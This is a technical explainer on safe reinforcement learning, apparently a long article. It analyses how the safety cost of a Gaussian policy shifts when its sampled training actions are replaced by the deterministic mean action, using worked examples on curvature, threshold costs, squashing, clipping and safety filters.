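# Why the safety cost of a reinforcement-learning policy can change when its random training actions are replaced by its mean action

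## Sampled actions in training and mean actions in evaluation

In reinforcement learning, a computer program improves a decision rule, called the policy, by trial and error. At each time step, the policy receives a description of the current state and returns an action. The environment, usually a simulator, then returns a new state and a number called the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds another number, the cost, which records unsafe events or resource use, and seeks a policy that collects as much reward as possible while keeping its cost within a limit. Typical applications are robots that must not hit obstacles or fall over, and controllers that must keep a power grid stable.

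Most of these algorithms train with random actions. In each state, the policy gives a probability distribution over actions, and the program samples one. The algorithm tries to keep the safety cost of these sampled actions under the limit. After training, engineers commonly remove the randomness and use the mean of the distribution in every state. This changes the behaviour even though the network weights stay the same, and the safety cost can rise in some tasks and fall in others.

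### Cost, episodes and the cost limit

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a typical version, with states, actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a non-negative cost function, a distribution of starting states, a time horizon and a cost limit d. An episode runs from a starting state until the environment terminates or the time horizon is reached. The episode cost is C = Σ cₜ, where cₜ is the cost at step t. The problem is to maximise the expected total reward subject to E[C] ≤ d.

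The tasks that recur in this literature come from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated environments. In its navigation tasks, a small robot steers towards a goal among hazards, and the cost at each step is the number of violations occurring at that step. In its velocity tasks, a simulated running body incurs a cost of one on every step on which it exceeds a speed threshold. Tetteh and Fleming use episodes of at most 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, so their runner may exceed the threshold on an average of 25 steps per episode. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy can satisfy it while far exceeding 25 in some episodes. In their example, a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10.

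Many definitions also discount later costs. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is below one. With γ = 0.99, a cost of one on each of 1,000 steps adds up to about 100 instead of 1,000. Software often mixes the conventions. Tetteh and Fleming, for example, train their value functions on discounted targets and then evaluate with undiscounted totals. A discounted training figure can therefore differ widely from an undiscounted test figure for reasons unrelated to action noise, even if the actions come from the same policy. Below, "cost" means the undiscounted episode total unless discounting is mentioned.

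### Why training adds noise and deployment removes it

Where actions are continuous, such as a motor torque or a steering angle, the policy is usually Gaussian:

a = μ(s) + σε

Here μ(s) is a neural network's output for state s, ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution at every step, and σ is the noise level. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a case of white-noise exploration, in which the noise has zero mean and bounded variance and is independent from one step to the next. If the action has k components, each with noise level σ, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the sampled action and μ(s) is σ√k. A robot with many joints can therefore act quite far from its mean action even when the noise in each joint is modest.

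The noise does two jobs in training. One is exploration: an algorithm that takes the same action every time it meets a state never observes what the alternatives would have brought. The other is less obvious and concerns the gradient, the direction in which to change the network weights. Policy-gradient methods estimate it without a model of the environment. They run the policy, record what followed each action, and weight the result by the gradient of the log-probability of that action. For a Gaussian with one action component,

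∇ log π(a | s) = (ε / σ) ∇μ(s)

so an action that happened to fall above the mean and led to a good outcome pulls the mean upwards, and one that led to a bad outcome pushes it down. With σ = 0 there is no density to differentiate and the formula breaks down. As σ shrinks, the factor 1/σ grows and the estimates become noisier.

Montenegro and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. Less noise brings the training objective closer to that of the deterministic policy the engineer will eventually use, but learning can then slow down severely and settle in a poor local optimum. Some methods learn a deterministic policy directly, and they have produced successful algorithms. However, Montenegro and colleagues say these methods are hard to analyse because they learn from data that a different policy collected, and that their practical versions are very sensitive to hyperparameters. Training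 with noise and removing it afterwards is simpler.

There are practical reasons to remove the noise. Montenegro and colleagues write that random controllers typically fall short of the reliability, safety and traceability standards of autonomous driving, industrial plants and robotics. A deterministic controller returns the same command in the same state, so an engineer can replay a failure and trace it to the state in which it began. It also reduces actuator jitter somewhat, because a policy with fresh noise at every step sends commands that vary even when the state barely changes. The switch only requires setting σ to zero and keeping μ, with no retraining.

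Many actors, including Tetteh and Fleming's controller, pass the Gaussian draw through a squashing function that keeps it within the permitted range. The "mean action" of such a policy is normally the squashed centre μ(s), which is not quite the average of the squashed draws. Here, the mean policy always takes that centre.

### One iteration of a Lagrangian method

A common way to train a policy under a cost limit is to turn the limit into a penalty. Lagrangian methods maximise the expected reward minus λ(E[C] − d), where d is the cost limit and the multiplier λ sets the weight of the penalty. PPO-Lagrangian applies this method to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that keeps each policy update small. One iteration goes as follows.

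The program first runs the current Gaussian policy and stores the resulting steps as a batch. Each action in the batch is the mean action μ(s) plus random noise. The benchmark script in *On-Policy Algorithms*, part of the documentation for the open-source safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, uses batches of 20,000 steps, or twenty full episodes of 1,000 steps, and a complete training run has 500 batches.

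Next the program averages the episode costs and updates the multiplier. The basic rule, as Spoor and colleagues give it, is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

where Ĉ is the measured average cost and η a step size. The price of cost rises while the measured cost exceeds the limit and falls while it does not. Some implementations replace this rule with a PID controller, which also reacts to the current size of the violation and to how fast the cost is rising. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another open-source library, contains a small example with a limit of 25, an initial multiplier of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and an episode cost of 50. Under the basic rule the violation of 25 would lift the multiplier to 0.876 in one go. SafePO instead uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the first step is about 0.035 however large the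 violation, and λ arrives at roughly 0.036. The price of cost then climbs over many batches.

The policy update follows. For each stored action the program estimates a reward advantage, meaning how much more reward followed the action than the policy usually obtains from that state, and a cost advantage of the same kind. The baseline for the cost advantage comes from a cost critic, a learned function that predicts future cost from a state, or from a state and an action. SafePO combines the two estimates as

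A = (A_reward − λ A_cost) / (1 + λ)

where the division keeps the size of the update steady as λ grows. PPO then raises the probability of actions with a positive combined advantage and lowers that of the others. For a Gaussian policy this means shifting μ(s) towards the draws that turned out well, and usually adjusting σ too. The next batch begins with the new weights.

This training loop never runs the mean policy. The rollouts contain sampled actions, the multiplier update uses the cost of those actions, and the cost critic learns the costs that follow when the policy keeps sampling. A Gaussian policy has zero probability of sampling the exact mean action. Training therefore adjusts μ(s) using the outcomes of actions sampled around it, without measuring the cost of an episode in which every action is μ(s). A later section, "What happens when the cost limit is enforced on sampled actions",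 covers the consequences of enforcing the limit on one policy and deploying another.

The same problem remains when the noise is added to the network weights instead of the actions. Montenegro and colleagues also study parameter-based exploration, in which the program perturbs the weights once at the start of an episode and then acts without noise for the rest of it. Each episode runs a deterministic policy, but that policy is a slightly perturbed version of the one the engineer will deploy.

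### The execution gap

Write J(μ, σ) for the expected episode cost when the policy acts with mean function μ and noise level σ:

J(μ, σ) = E[Σ cₜ], with aₜ = μ(sₜ) + σεₜ

The sampled cost is J(μ, σ) at the noise level that training has reached. The mean-policy cost is J(μ, 0). The execution gap is the difference

G = J(μ, 0) − J(μ, σ)

and it is positive when deployment is less safe than training suggested. If a policy has a sampled cost of 24 and a mean-policy cost of 31, the gap is +7, and a policy that met a limit of 25 in training breaks it in use. The sign alone does not settle compliance, though. A policy that goes from 5 to 12 has the same gap and remains well inside the limit.

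Both terms use the same weights, starting states and environment. J(μ, 0) is still an expectation over everything random outside the policy, such as the layout of the hazards, so a deterministic policy's cost also varies between episodes. The gap describes one trained network and does not compare the best random policy with the best deterministic one. Similarly, for reward, Montenegro and colleagues define the expected returns of the noisy and deterministic policies as separate objectives, and the weights that maximize one need not maximize the other.

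Since σ usually changes during training, the gap usually changes too. If a policy's noise has almost vanished by the end of training, the gap will be small unless small changes in action matter a great deal in its task. The gap can be larger if the noise is still broad when training stops.

### Which policy published costs describe

Whether a cost in a benchmark table is J(μ, σ) or J(μ, 0) depends on the training library and on the person who runs the evaluation. Safety-Gymnasium does not determine this, because an environment returns a cost for whatever action it receives.

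OmniSafe uses both conventions. The prediction method of its Gaussian actor has a "deterministic" flag. When the flag is on, the method returns the mean of the distribution, and when it is off, which is the default, the method returns a sample. The evaluation routine for offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed dataset, turns the flag on and so measures the mean-policy cost. For on-policy algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian, which learn only from the current policy's own rollouts, OmniSafe logs the sampled episode cost as EpCost while it gathers training data. The code for off-policy algorithms, which reuse older data, has a separate entry, TestEpCost, so users can plot either curve. The name TestEpCost does not show whether the test episodes use mean or sampled actions, but Tetteh and Fleming plot "deterministic test return" alongside mean cost for a group of runs with OmniSafe logs, which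 suggests that they use mean actions.

*On-Policy Algorithms* gives OmniSafe's main results as a table of rewards and costs on Safety-Gymnasium tasks after ten million training steps with a cost limit of 25, alongside training curves. It does not specify whether the costs in the table come from sampled or mean actions. OmniSafe's *Case Study* is clearer because it plots the distribution of all episode costs during training against the limit. Its stated purpose is to compare how safely algorithms explore, so training cost is the right quantity. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* describes a multiplier that responds to the cost of the current training episodes, but does not state which actions produced the reported results.

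Outside safe reinforcement learning, the mean action is a common default. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used general library, turns on the deterministic flag in its evaluation function by default, as shown in *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.evaluation*. That code is from an older version, but the current documentation, *Evaluation Helper*, still includes the flag. Moving a trained policy from one library's evaluation function to another's can therefore change whether it is tested with sampled or mean actions, even if the user edits no code that mentions noise.

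Some papers state which actions they use in evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the final policy over 50 episodes using mean actions instead of samples, and shows the training curves separately. Comparing the two is a poor way to measure the execution gap for the paper's own method, because another setting also changes between training and testing. In that method, the policy proposes a subgoal and a trajectory optimiser plans a collision-free path to it. The optimiser has its own penalty weight, which is held fixed in training and adjusted at test time. Yang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower number of violations at test time to that adjustment, but the policy switches from sampled to mean subgoals at the same time, and how much this switch contributes to the improvement is unknown.

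Tetteh and Fleming also state explicitly that they run each final policy for 100 episodes with the deterministic mean action, on fresh layouts and independently of training. On PointGoal1, a navigation task, three of their five algorithms (SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS) have mean costs between 47 and 52, against a limit of 25. The policies were therefore unsafe when tested with the mean action, but we can't tell from these costs whether they were already unsafe with their noise on. An appendix includes one run, on the Ant velocity task, in which the training log and the final test differ sharply, though in reward rather than cost. The run logged a return of 2,715 after 688,000 interactions, and its final deterministic policy obtained −628. The missing noise is only one possible explanation, because training continued for several hundred thousand interactions between the two measurements,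 and Tetteh and Fleming describe the run's multiplier as unstable.

Other work reports costs measured during training. Spoor and colleagues train PPO-Lagrangian and a PID variant with OmniSafe and report return and cost averaged over the final 5% of training. PPO learns from actions sampled from its own policy, so these are the costs of sampled actions. They are also averages over many versions of the policy, because the weights keep changing during that final 5%, which is 1.75 million steps in a run of 35 million.

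Research on safe exploration focuses on training cost, because the harm happens while the system learns. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require the expected cost to stay within the limit in every training episode, and they plot cost over the course of learning for simulated tasks and a remote-controlled race car. Their formal setting has no execution gap, because such a gap requires a policy that explores by adding noise to its own actions. Their policy is a deterministic function of the state, and it explores because a constraint makes it visit situations about which the learned model is uncertain. The "sampling" in the title refers to candidate models of the environment, not to actions.

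The difference in reporting practice is easiest to see where several groups publish a cost for the same algorithm, task and limit. For PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, the published averages are these:

| Source | Actions behind the cost | Training steps | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoor and colleagues | sampled, last 5% of training | 35 million | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| OmniSafe | not specified | 10 million | 13.0 | 25.8 |
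| Tetteh and Fleming | mean action, after training | 1 million | 10.2 | 55 |

Subtracting the first row from the last gives about +30, which is not the execution gap because the two policies are different networks, and one had 35 times as much training as the other. After a million steps, the multiplier may not yet have brought even the sampled cost down to the limit. The lower return in the last row also suggests that its policy had learned less. Measuring the gap would require running either network with both sampled and mean actions.

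## How the shape of the cost decides which way the gap goes

Whether removing the noise lowers or raises the cost depends on how the cost varies with the action around the mean. A single decision shows this most simply. In a fixed state, the cost of the step is a function c(a) of the action alone. The mean policy incurs c(μ). The sampled policy incurs E[c(μ + η)] on average, where η is noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The execution gap for this one decision is

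g = c(μ) − E[c(μ + η)]

In a full episode, each action also affects which states come next. The section "How small changes in action lead to different states" covers this effect.

### Curvature

If the noise is small and the cost is smooth, a Taylor expansion around the mean action gives

c(μ + η) ≈ c(μ) + ∇c(μ)ᵀη + ½ ηᵀHη

where H, the curvature of the cost, is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the action. Averaging over the noise removes the slope term, because η has mean zero. The average of ηᵀHη is tr(HΣ), the sum of the diagonal entries of HΣ. Subtracting from c(μ) leaves

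g ≈ −½ tr(HΣ)

The slope of the cost does not affect the gap. If the cost is a straight line, the effects of draws above and below the mean cancel, however steep the line is. If the cost curves upwards like a bowl, the gap is negative and the mean policy has the lower cost; if it curves downwards, the gap is positive. With equal and independent noise in every component of the action, the gap is −½σ² times the sum of the cost's second derivatives, so halving σ cuts the gap to a quarter.

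Energy use is the standard example of a bowl-shaped cost. If c(a) = a², the sampled policy's expected cost is μ² + σ² and the mean policy's is μ², so the gap is −σ². For a robot with six motors, noise of σ = 0.3 in each and episodes of 1,000 steps, the noise adds 6 × 0.09 × 1,000 = 540 to the sampled policy's expected cost, whatever the robot is doing.

When an action has several components, the cost can curve upward in one and downward in another, with opposite effects on the gap. For example, if c = 1 + a₁² − a₂² for actions between −1 and 1, the gap is σ₂² − σ₁² as long as the noise rarely reaches the bounds. It is zero if both components are equally noisy, positive if the second is noisier, and negative if the first is. Many Gaussian policies learn a separate σ for each component, so their gap can change sign during training even if μ doesn't change.

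When the noise is large, we need a different argument. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. For such functions, Jensen's inequality states that E[c(a)] ≥ c(E[a]). The mean of a Gaussian is μ, so the gap of a convex cost is zero or negative at every noise level. Unlike the Taylor formula, this also covers costs with a kink. Suppose a motor's cost is zero up to a load L and a − L above it. If the mean action is exactly L, the second derivative does not exist there, but the mean policy's cost is still zero and the sampled policy's is about 0.4σ. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) combines Jensen's inequality and the Taylor expansion into a bound, which "What happens when the cost limit is enforced on sampled actions"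 explains.

For a concave cost, which curves downwards everywhere, the inequality reverses and the gap is zero or positive. Such costs are rarer because a non-negative function cannot curve downwards along the whole real line unless it is constant. However, a cost can curve downwards over part of the range, as when damage levels off. For example, c(a) = a²/(1 + a²) curves upwards near zero but downwards once |a| exceeds about 0.58. At μ = 1 the formula gives a gap of +0.25σ². With this cost, the mean policy can therefore be safer in one state and less safe in another.

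### Yes/no costs

Many safety costs count unsafe steps, assigning one to a step if something unsafe happens and zero otherwise. As a function of the action, such a cost is flat except for a jump at the edge of the hazard. Its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the curvature formula gives a gap of zero, which is usually wrong.

Let p be the probability that a sampled action lands in the hazard. The sampled policy's expected cost for the step is then p, and the gap is the mean policy's cost minus p. If the mean action μ lies in the hazard, the mean policy's cost is 1 and the gap is 1 − p. Otherwise, its cost is 0 and the gap is −p.

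Two examples show how much this can matter. In each, the policy faces the same decision on 100 steps, with fresh noise every time.

In case A, a motor shakes dangerously in a narrow band of speeds, and the mean command is at the center of the band. The band extends 0.1 to either side, and σ is 0.5. A sampled command falls in the band only if |ε| < 0.2, which has a probability of 0.159, so the sampled cost is about 15.9. The mean policy gives the central command every time, so its cost is 100.

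In case B, the motor overheats at every command above a threshold. The mean command is 0.1 below the threshold, and σ is 0.1. A draw crosses the threshold if ε > 1. This again has a probability of 0.159, so the sampled cost is about 15.9. The mean policy never crosses the threshold, so its cost is 0.

Both policies stay within the cost limit of 25 in training. Without the noise, the first policy's cost is four times the limit, and the second has no violations. The spread of training costs would not distinguish them either, because each episode's cost is the number of violations in 100 independent draws, with practically the same probability of a violation for both policies. The two cases differ only in where the mean action lies, which the cost log does not record.

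They do come apart as the noise level changes. These are the expected costs over 100 steps:

| Noise level σ | Case A, mean in the middle of a narrow strip | Case B, mean just outside a wide hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.9 | 42.1 |
| 0.25 | 31.1 | 34.5 |
| 0.1 | 68.3 | 15.9 |
| 0.05 | 95.4 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

Curvature still explains the direction, provided one looks at the averaged cost instead of the raw one. Write C(μ, v) for the average cost when the mean is μ and the noise variance is v. The averaging smooths the cliffs away, and for Gaussian noise C obeys the heat equation, ∂C/∂v = ½ ∂²C/∂μ². Adding up the changes between no noise and variance σ² gives

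g = −½ ∫ ∂²C/∂μ² dv, for v from 0 to σ²

which is exact as long as the mean is not right on the edge of a hazard. In case A the averaged cost is a hump centred on the strip. It curves downwards at μ for every noise level, and the gap is positive. In case B the mean lies on the lower flank of a rising curve, which bends upwards there, and the gap is negative. The small-noise formula failed because it used the curvature at v = 0 only.

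If the hazard has a single edge, as in case B, the mean lies in the hazard exactly when p is above one half, because a Gaussian has half its probability on each side of μ. Removing the noise therefore rounds p to zero or one, so a state in which 40% of draws are unsafe becomes safe, and one in which 60% are unsafe becomes a certain violation. This does not hold when the hazard is a narrow strip, because p can then be small even if the mean is in the hazard.

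Broad noise also makes a narrow hazard hard to learn about. In case A, moving the mean from the centre of the strip to its edge lowers the sampled cost only from 15.9 to 15.5, while the mean-policy cost drops from 100 to 0 just beyond the edge. The policy gradient depends on the small change in sampled cost, so even a slight reward for the central command can keep the mean at the centre.

Extra action components widen this gap. Suppose a violation requires two components to both be within 0.1 of their means, with σ = 0.5 in each. The sampled cost over 100 steps falls to 2.5, and with three components it falls to 0.4, while the mean policy's cost is still 100. In Case B, extra components raise the sampled cost instead. If each of six components has its own threshold one σ above its mean, at least one crosses its threshold on 65% of draws, while the mean policy's cost remains zero. A policy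 that controls many joints can therefore look very unsafe in training merely because a violation occurs when any one of them crosses its threshold.

Real episodes mix the two cases. If 16 of the 100 steps are like A and 84 are like B, the sampled cost is 15.9 and the mean-policy cost is 16. The totals are nearly equal, even though switching to the mean action makes the 84 B steps safe and the 16 A steps unsafe every time.

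### Squashed actions

So far the noise has entered the action directly. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced an algorithm, SAC, that instead draws u = μ + σε from an unbounded Gaussian and executes a = tanh(u). The S-shaped function tanh keeps every action component between −1 and 1. According to *D2 Actor Critic* (2025), this tanh-squashed Gaussian is the most common action distribution in continuous control.

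The mean policy takes the action tanh(μ), which is the median of the random policy's executed actions because tanh preserves order and half the draws fall on each side of μ. With μ = σ = 1, the median is 0.76, but the mean is about 0.55 because tanh compresses the draws above μ much more than those below.

The squashed centre is not the most probable action either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces*, write out the density of the squashed action:

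p(a) = 1/(1 − a²) × N(artanh(a); μ, σ²)

where N is the Gaussian density. The factor 1/(1 − a²) grows towards the bounds and pulls the peak outwards. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at the value of u that solves u = μ + 2σ² tanh(u). For μ = σ = 1 this is u ≈ 2.99, or an action of 0.995. So this one policy has a mean of 0.55, a median of 0.76 and a mode of 0.995, and "take the centre of the distribution" could refer to any of them.

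*TAAC* (2021), a paper on an actor-critic method for continuous control, uses tanh(μ) for evaluation as an approximate mode because the exact mode is hard to obtain. It also explains that noise remains at the end of training because SAC-style objectives hold the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, at a preset level, which keeps σ from vanishing as the policy improves. Evaluating with sampled actions can therefore understate the policy's performance.

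Chen and colleagues argue that tanh(μ) is a biased choice. They modified SAC so that in evaluation it searches a grid of about 5,000 values for the most probable action, the mode. They compared this version with standard SAC on four simulated humanoid tasks with 61 action components, using five random seeds, and report higher reward for the mode on all four. This is evidence that the choice of centre matters when there are many components, but weaker evidence that the mode is the right centre, since the most probable action need not have the best outcome. The experiment did not measure safety cost. The mode lies closer to the bounds than tanh(μ), so in the same state it would increase any cost that grows with effort.

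Squashing can also reverse the sign of a gap. The sign depends on the curvature of c(tanh(u)) as a function of u, because the noise is added to u. A cost proportional to the action, such as fuel burned per unit of throttle, has zero gap under a plain Gaussian. With the squashed policy above, the mean policy burns 0.76 per step and the sampled policy 0.55, a gap of +21 over 100 steps. For the energy cost a², a plain Gaussian with μ = σ = 1 has an expected cost of 2 and its mean policy has a cost of 1, so the gap is −1. After squashing, the sampled cost is 0.55 and the mean-policy cost is 0.58, so the gap is slightly positive. For small noise, the sign changes where tanh(μ) reaches about 0.58. Beyond that point, the noise mostly moves actions away from the bound towards zero, where they use less energy.

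Tanh squashing has less effect on yes/no costs with a single threshold. Tanh preserves order, so a draw crosses the threshold after squashing exactly when it crossed the corresponding point before squashing, and the rounding rule still applies.

### Clipping at the bounds

Some policies don't use tanh. *FastDSAC* (2026), a method for training simulated humanoids to walk, uses a plain Gaussian and bounds its mean instead, partly because the gradient of tanh nearly vanishes close to the bounds. Draws can still fall outside the range that a motor accepts, so they are usually clipped. If the range is −1 to 1, a draw of 1.3 becomes 1.

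Suppose μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. Half of the draws exceed 1, and clipping sets them to exactly 1. The average executed action is 0.80, while the mean policy always takes 1. If each step at full torque adds 1 to the safety cost, the expected cost over 100 steps is 50 with sampled actions and 100 with the mean action. A tanh-squashed policy would behave differently, because tanh approaches the bound without reaching it.

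Clipping can also remove almost all of the noise. If the mean is unbounded and the network outputs μ = 2, about 98% of draws clip to 1, so the sampled and mean policies are nearly the same. In that case, a large σ in the training log doesn't mean the gap is large.

### Policies with more than one peak

A robot heading straight for an obstacle can pass it on the left or on the right. Both actions are safe, but their average leads into the obstacle. More generally, the set of actions that keep a system safe can consist of separate pieces with unsafe actions between them (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026, *Safe Score Matching*). A deterministic policy has to pick its action from one piece. A single Gaussian averages across the pieces or puts some probability on the unsafe actions between them.

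Li and colleagues instead use a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into an action. Its action distribution can have as many peaks as the task requires. In safe states, they train the policy towards a distribution proportional to exp(αQ) over the safe actions, where Q is the estimated future reward and α controls how strongly the policy favours actions with high Q. This distribution can have several peaks because Q has several maxima or because the safe actions form separate regions. In a simulated task, a quadrotor controlled by the trained policy started from almost the same position each time and flew to the left of the obstacles in some runs and to the right in others.

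Averaging the actions of such a policy would be a mistake. Suppose half of its draws centre on −0.5 and half on +0.5, each with σ = 0.1, and actions between −0.2 and 0.2 hit the obstacle at a cost of 1 each. Over 100 such decisions, sampling gives an expected cost of about 0.1, while always taking the average action, zero, gives a cost of 100. A diffusion policy also has no explicit μ, so an engineer who wants a deterministic version has to construct one, for instance by fixing the initial noise or by choosing the draw that a learned critic rates best. Each method produces a different policy with its own cost.

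An ordinary Gaussian policy can also produce case A if it is centred on the obstacle and broad enough that most of its draws pass to one side or the other. It is unclear how often training ends with such a policy. Its position is unstable, since any small shift of the mean makes one side more likely, and Li and colleagues write that Gaussian policies often collapse onto one option, sometimes the worse one. A policy that has collapsed onto a safe route, with little noise left, has a small gap. The risk of case A is higher when an entropy target keeps the noise broad.

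Squashing can produce two peaks even when there is no obstacle. By the equation for the mode above, a tanh-squashed Gaussian with μ = 0 has two peaks when σ exceeds about 0.71. At σ = 1 the peaks lie near −0.96 and +0.96, and the density there is almost twice the density at zero, which is the mean policy's action. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) notes that a different squashing function, the error function, turns a zero-mean Gaussian with variance ½ into a uniform distribution, which has no peak.

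### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each proposed action before the system executes it and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) studies filters that choose the closest safe action, which is called projection. The filter projects the single action that a deterministic policy proposes, or every action drawn from a random policy. The filtered actions of a random policy are still random, but because the filter moves all unsafe draws to the edge of the safe set, a large share of the probability can pile up there.

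Clipping is the simplest projection, with the permitted range as the safe set, so the earlier arithmetic carries over. The average of the projected draws generally differs from the projection of the mean, and the difference depends on how the filter handles randomness. Projecting draws is not the only option. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, also consider drawing again until the action is safe, which cuts off the unsafe part of the Gaussian and rescales the rest. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, mention a method that projects the mean first, samples around the projected mean, and then projects again. With actions safe up to 1 and σ = 0.5, the alternatives compare as follows:

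| Procedure in training | Action of the mean policy | Average sampled action |
|---|---|---|
| Centre at 1, project each draw | 1 | 0.80 |
| Centre at 2, project each draw | 1 | 0.996 |
| Centre at 2, project the centre to 1, sample, project each draw | 1 | 0.80 |
| Centre at 1, draw again until safe | 1 | 0.60 |

All four deploy the same action. For a cost proportional to the action, the gap ranges from almost nothing to +0.40 per step.

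The case in the second row is plausible. Markgraf and colleagues point out that a projection sends many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so they all earn the same reward. If the filter is part of the environment, training therefore does not favour a proposal just outside the safe set over one far outside it. In their quadrotor illustration, which uses a deterministic policy, the proposed action was still outside the safe set after 50 update steps. If the mean of a Gaussian policy drifts far outside the set in this way, the policy executes nearly the same action at the edge of the set on every draw, and the gap shrinks.

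A common countermeasure is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. The penalty is often the squared distance between the proposed action and the executed one. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The squared distance to a convex set is a convex function of the proposed action, so by Jensen's inequality the mean policy's penalty in a given state is never larger than the sampled policy's average penalty. Smaller interventions are therefore expected after the noise is removed, and they do not show that the policy has learned to avoid the edge of the safe set.

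If the filter's safe set is correct, neither the sampled policy nor the mean policy violates the constraint, and a gap can remain only in other costs such as energy. If the safe set is wrong, a gap in the yes/no cost can return, in either direction. Suppose the filter allows actions up to 1 but the true limit is 0.95, again with σ = 0.5. A policy centred on 1 violates the true limit on 54% of steps when its actions are sampled and on every step when it takes its mean action. A policy centred on 0.9 violates the limit on 46% of steps when sampled and on none when it takes its mean action.

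## How small changes in action lead to different states

The analysis of a single decision holds the state fixed, but in an episode each action also affects the next state. A policy that always takes its mean action can therefore soon reach states that it rarely or never reached in training. How far its path diverges from one with random actions depends on the system's dynamics. After 50 steps, a difference of 0.01 shrinks to 0.00005 if the system reduces every deviation by 10% per step, but grows to 1.17 if the system enlarges deviations by 10% per step, as a pole balanced on its end might.

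An engineer cannot reliably estimate the change in safety cost by comparing the immediate costs of the mean and sampled actions in states stored during training. The mean policy may never visit most of those states, and may instead mostly visit states that are rare in the training data. An action with no immediate cost can also lead to cost later.

### The performance-difference identity

Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards when the policy samples every action. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted cost when the policy takes action a in state s and samples every action after that. V(s) is then the average of Q(s, a) over the sampled actions, and Q(s, μ(s)) − V(s) is the change in expected cost when the policy takes the mean action μ(s) for one step only.

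To get from one step to a whole episode, imagine a series of hybrid policies. Hybrid k takes the mean action for the first k steps and samples from then on, so hybrid 0 is the sampled policy, and the hybrids approach the mean policy as k grows. Hybrids k and k + 1 act identically for the first k steps and therefore arrive in the same states, which are the states the mean policy reaches. Then one of them samples and the other takes the mean action, after which both sample. Their costs differ by γᵏ times the average of Q(s, μ(s)) − V(s) over those states. Adding up all these differences gives

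G_γ = 1/(1−γ) × E[Q(s, μ(s)) − V(s)], averaged over the states s that the mean policy visits

where G_γ is the execution gap in discounted cost. The average gives a visit at step t the weight (1−γ)γᵗ, so that the weights sum to one, and the factor 1/(1−γ) restores the total.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved this identity for the rewards of any two policies. It holds for any quantity that adds up over steps, and *CSPO* (2026), which presents a safe reinforcement-learning method, applies it separately to the reward and to each cost. For the undiscounted episode cost, the identity has no γ and sums Q(s, μ(s)) − V(s) over the steps of the episode, where Q and V count only the remaining steps.

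The identity is exact at every noise level and requires no smoothness. It is hard to evaluate from a training batch because it combines the sampled policy's Q and V with states visited by the mean policy, and the batch has only the sampled policy's states. If the hybrids are reversed, so that they sample first and switch to the mean action later, the training states are the right ones, but Q and V must describe future costs under the mean policy, which training did not measure.

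Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give a bound on the error from using the old policy's states anyway. They need one because their algorithm, CPO, has to judge a new policy from data that the previous version collected. In their bound, the cost increase is at most the average over the old states, divided by 1−γ, plus an allowance of

2γε/(1−γ)² × D

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. D is the total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions, averaged over the states the old policy visits. This distance ranges from zero, for identical distributions, to one, for distributions that don't overlap.

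D is usually small between successive versions of a Gaussian policy. Between a Gaussian policy and its mean action, D is one however small σ is, because the Gaussian has zero probability of choosing exactly the mean action, which the mean policy always chooses. With γ = 0.99, the allowance is then 19,800ε. Assuming that the two policies have no states in common would give an allowance of only 200ε, so the bound is true but useless here. CPO limits each update by the KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, and the KL divergence from the Gaussian to its mean action is infinite. CPO's guarantee of near-compliance after each update therefore doesn't cover removing the noise after training.

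Small noise in the action has a limited effect on which states the system reaches if the environment responds gradually to the action. Montenegro and colleagues assume that changing an action by a distance δ changes the log-probability of any next state by at most a constant times δ, and the reward by at most another constant times δ. Many safety tasks don't meet these conditions. A yes/no cost jumps at the edge of the hazard, and in a simulator without randomness, a slightly different action usually leads to a next state that had zero probability under the original action.

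### When Q is convex in the action

Removing the noise cannot raise the discounted cost if Q(s, a) is convex in a in every state the mean policy visits and μ(s) is the true mean of the executed actions. By Jensen's inequality, Q(s, μ(s)) is then at most the average of Q(s, a), which is V(s), so every term in the identity is zero or negative. If Q is instead concave in all these states, removing the noise cannot lower the cost.

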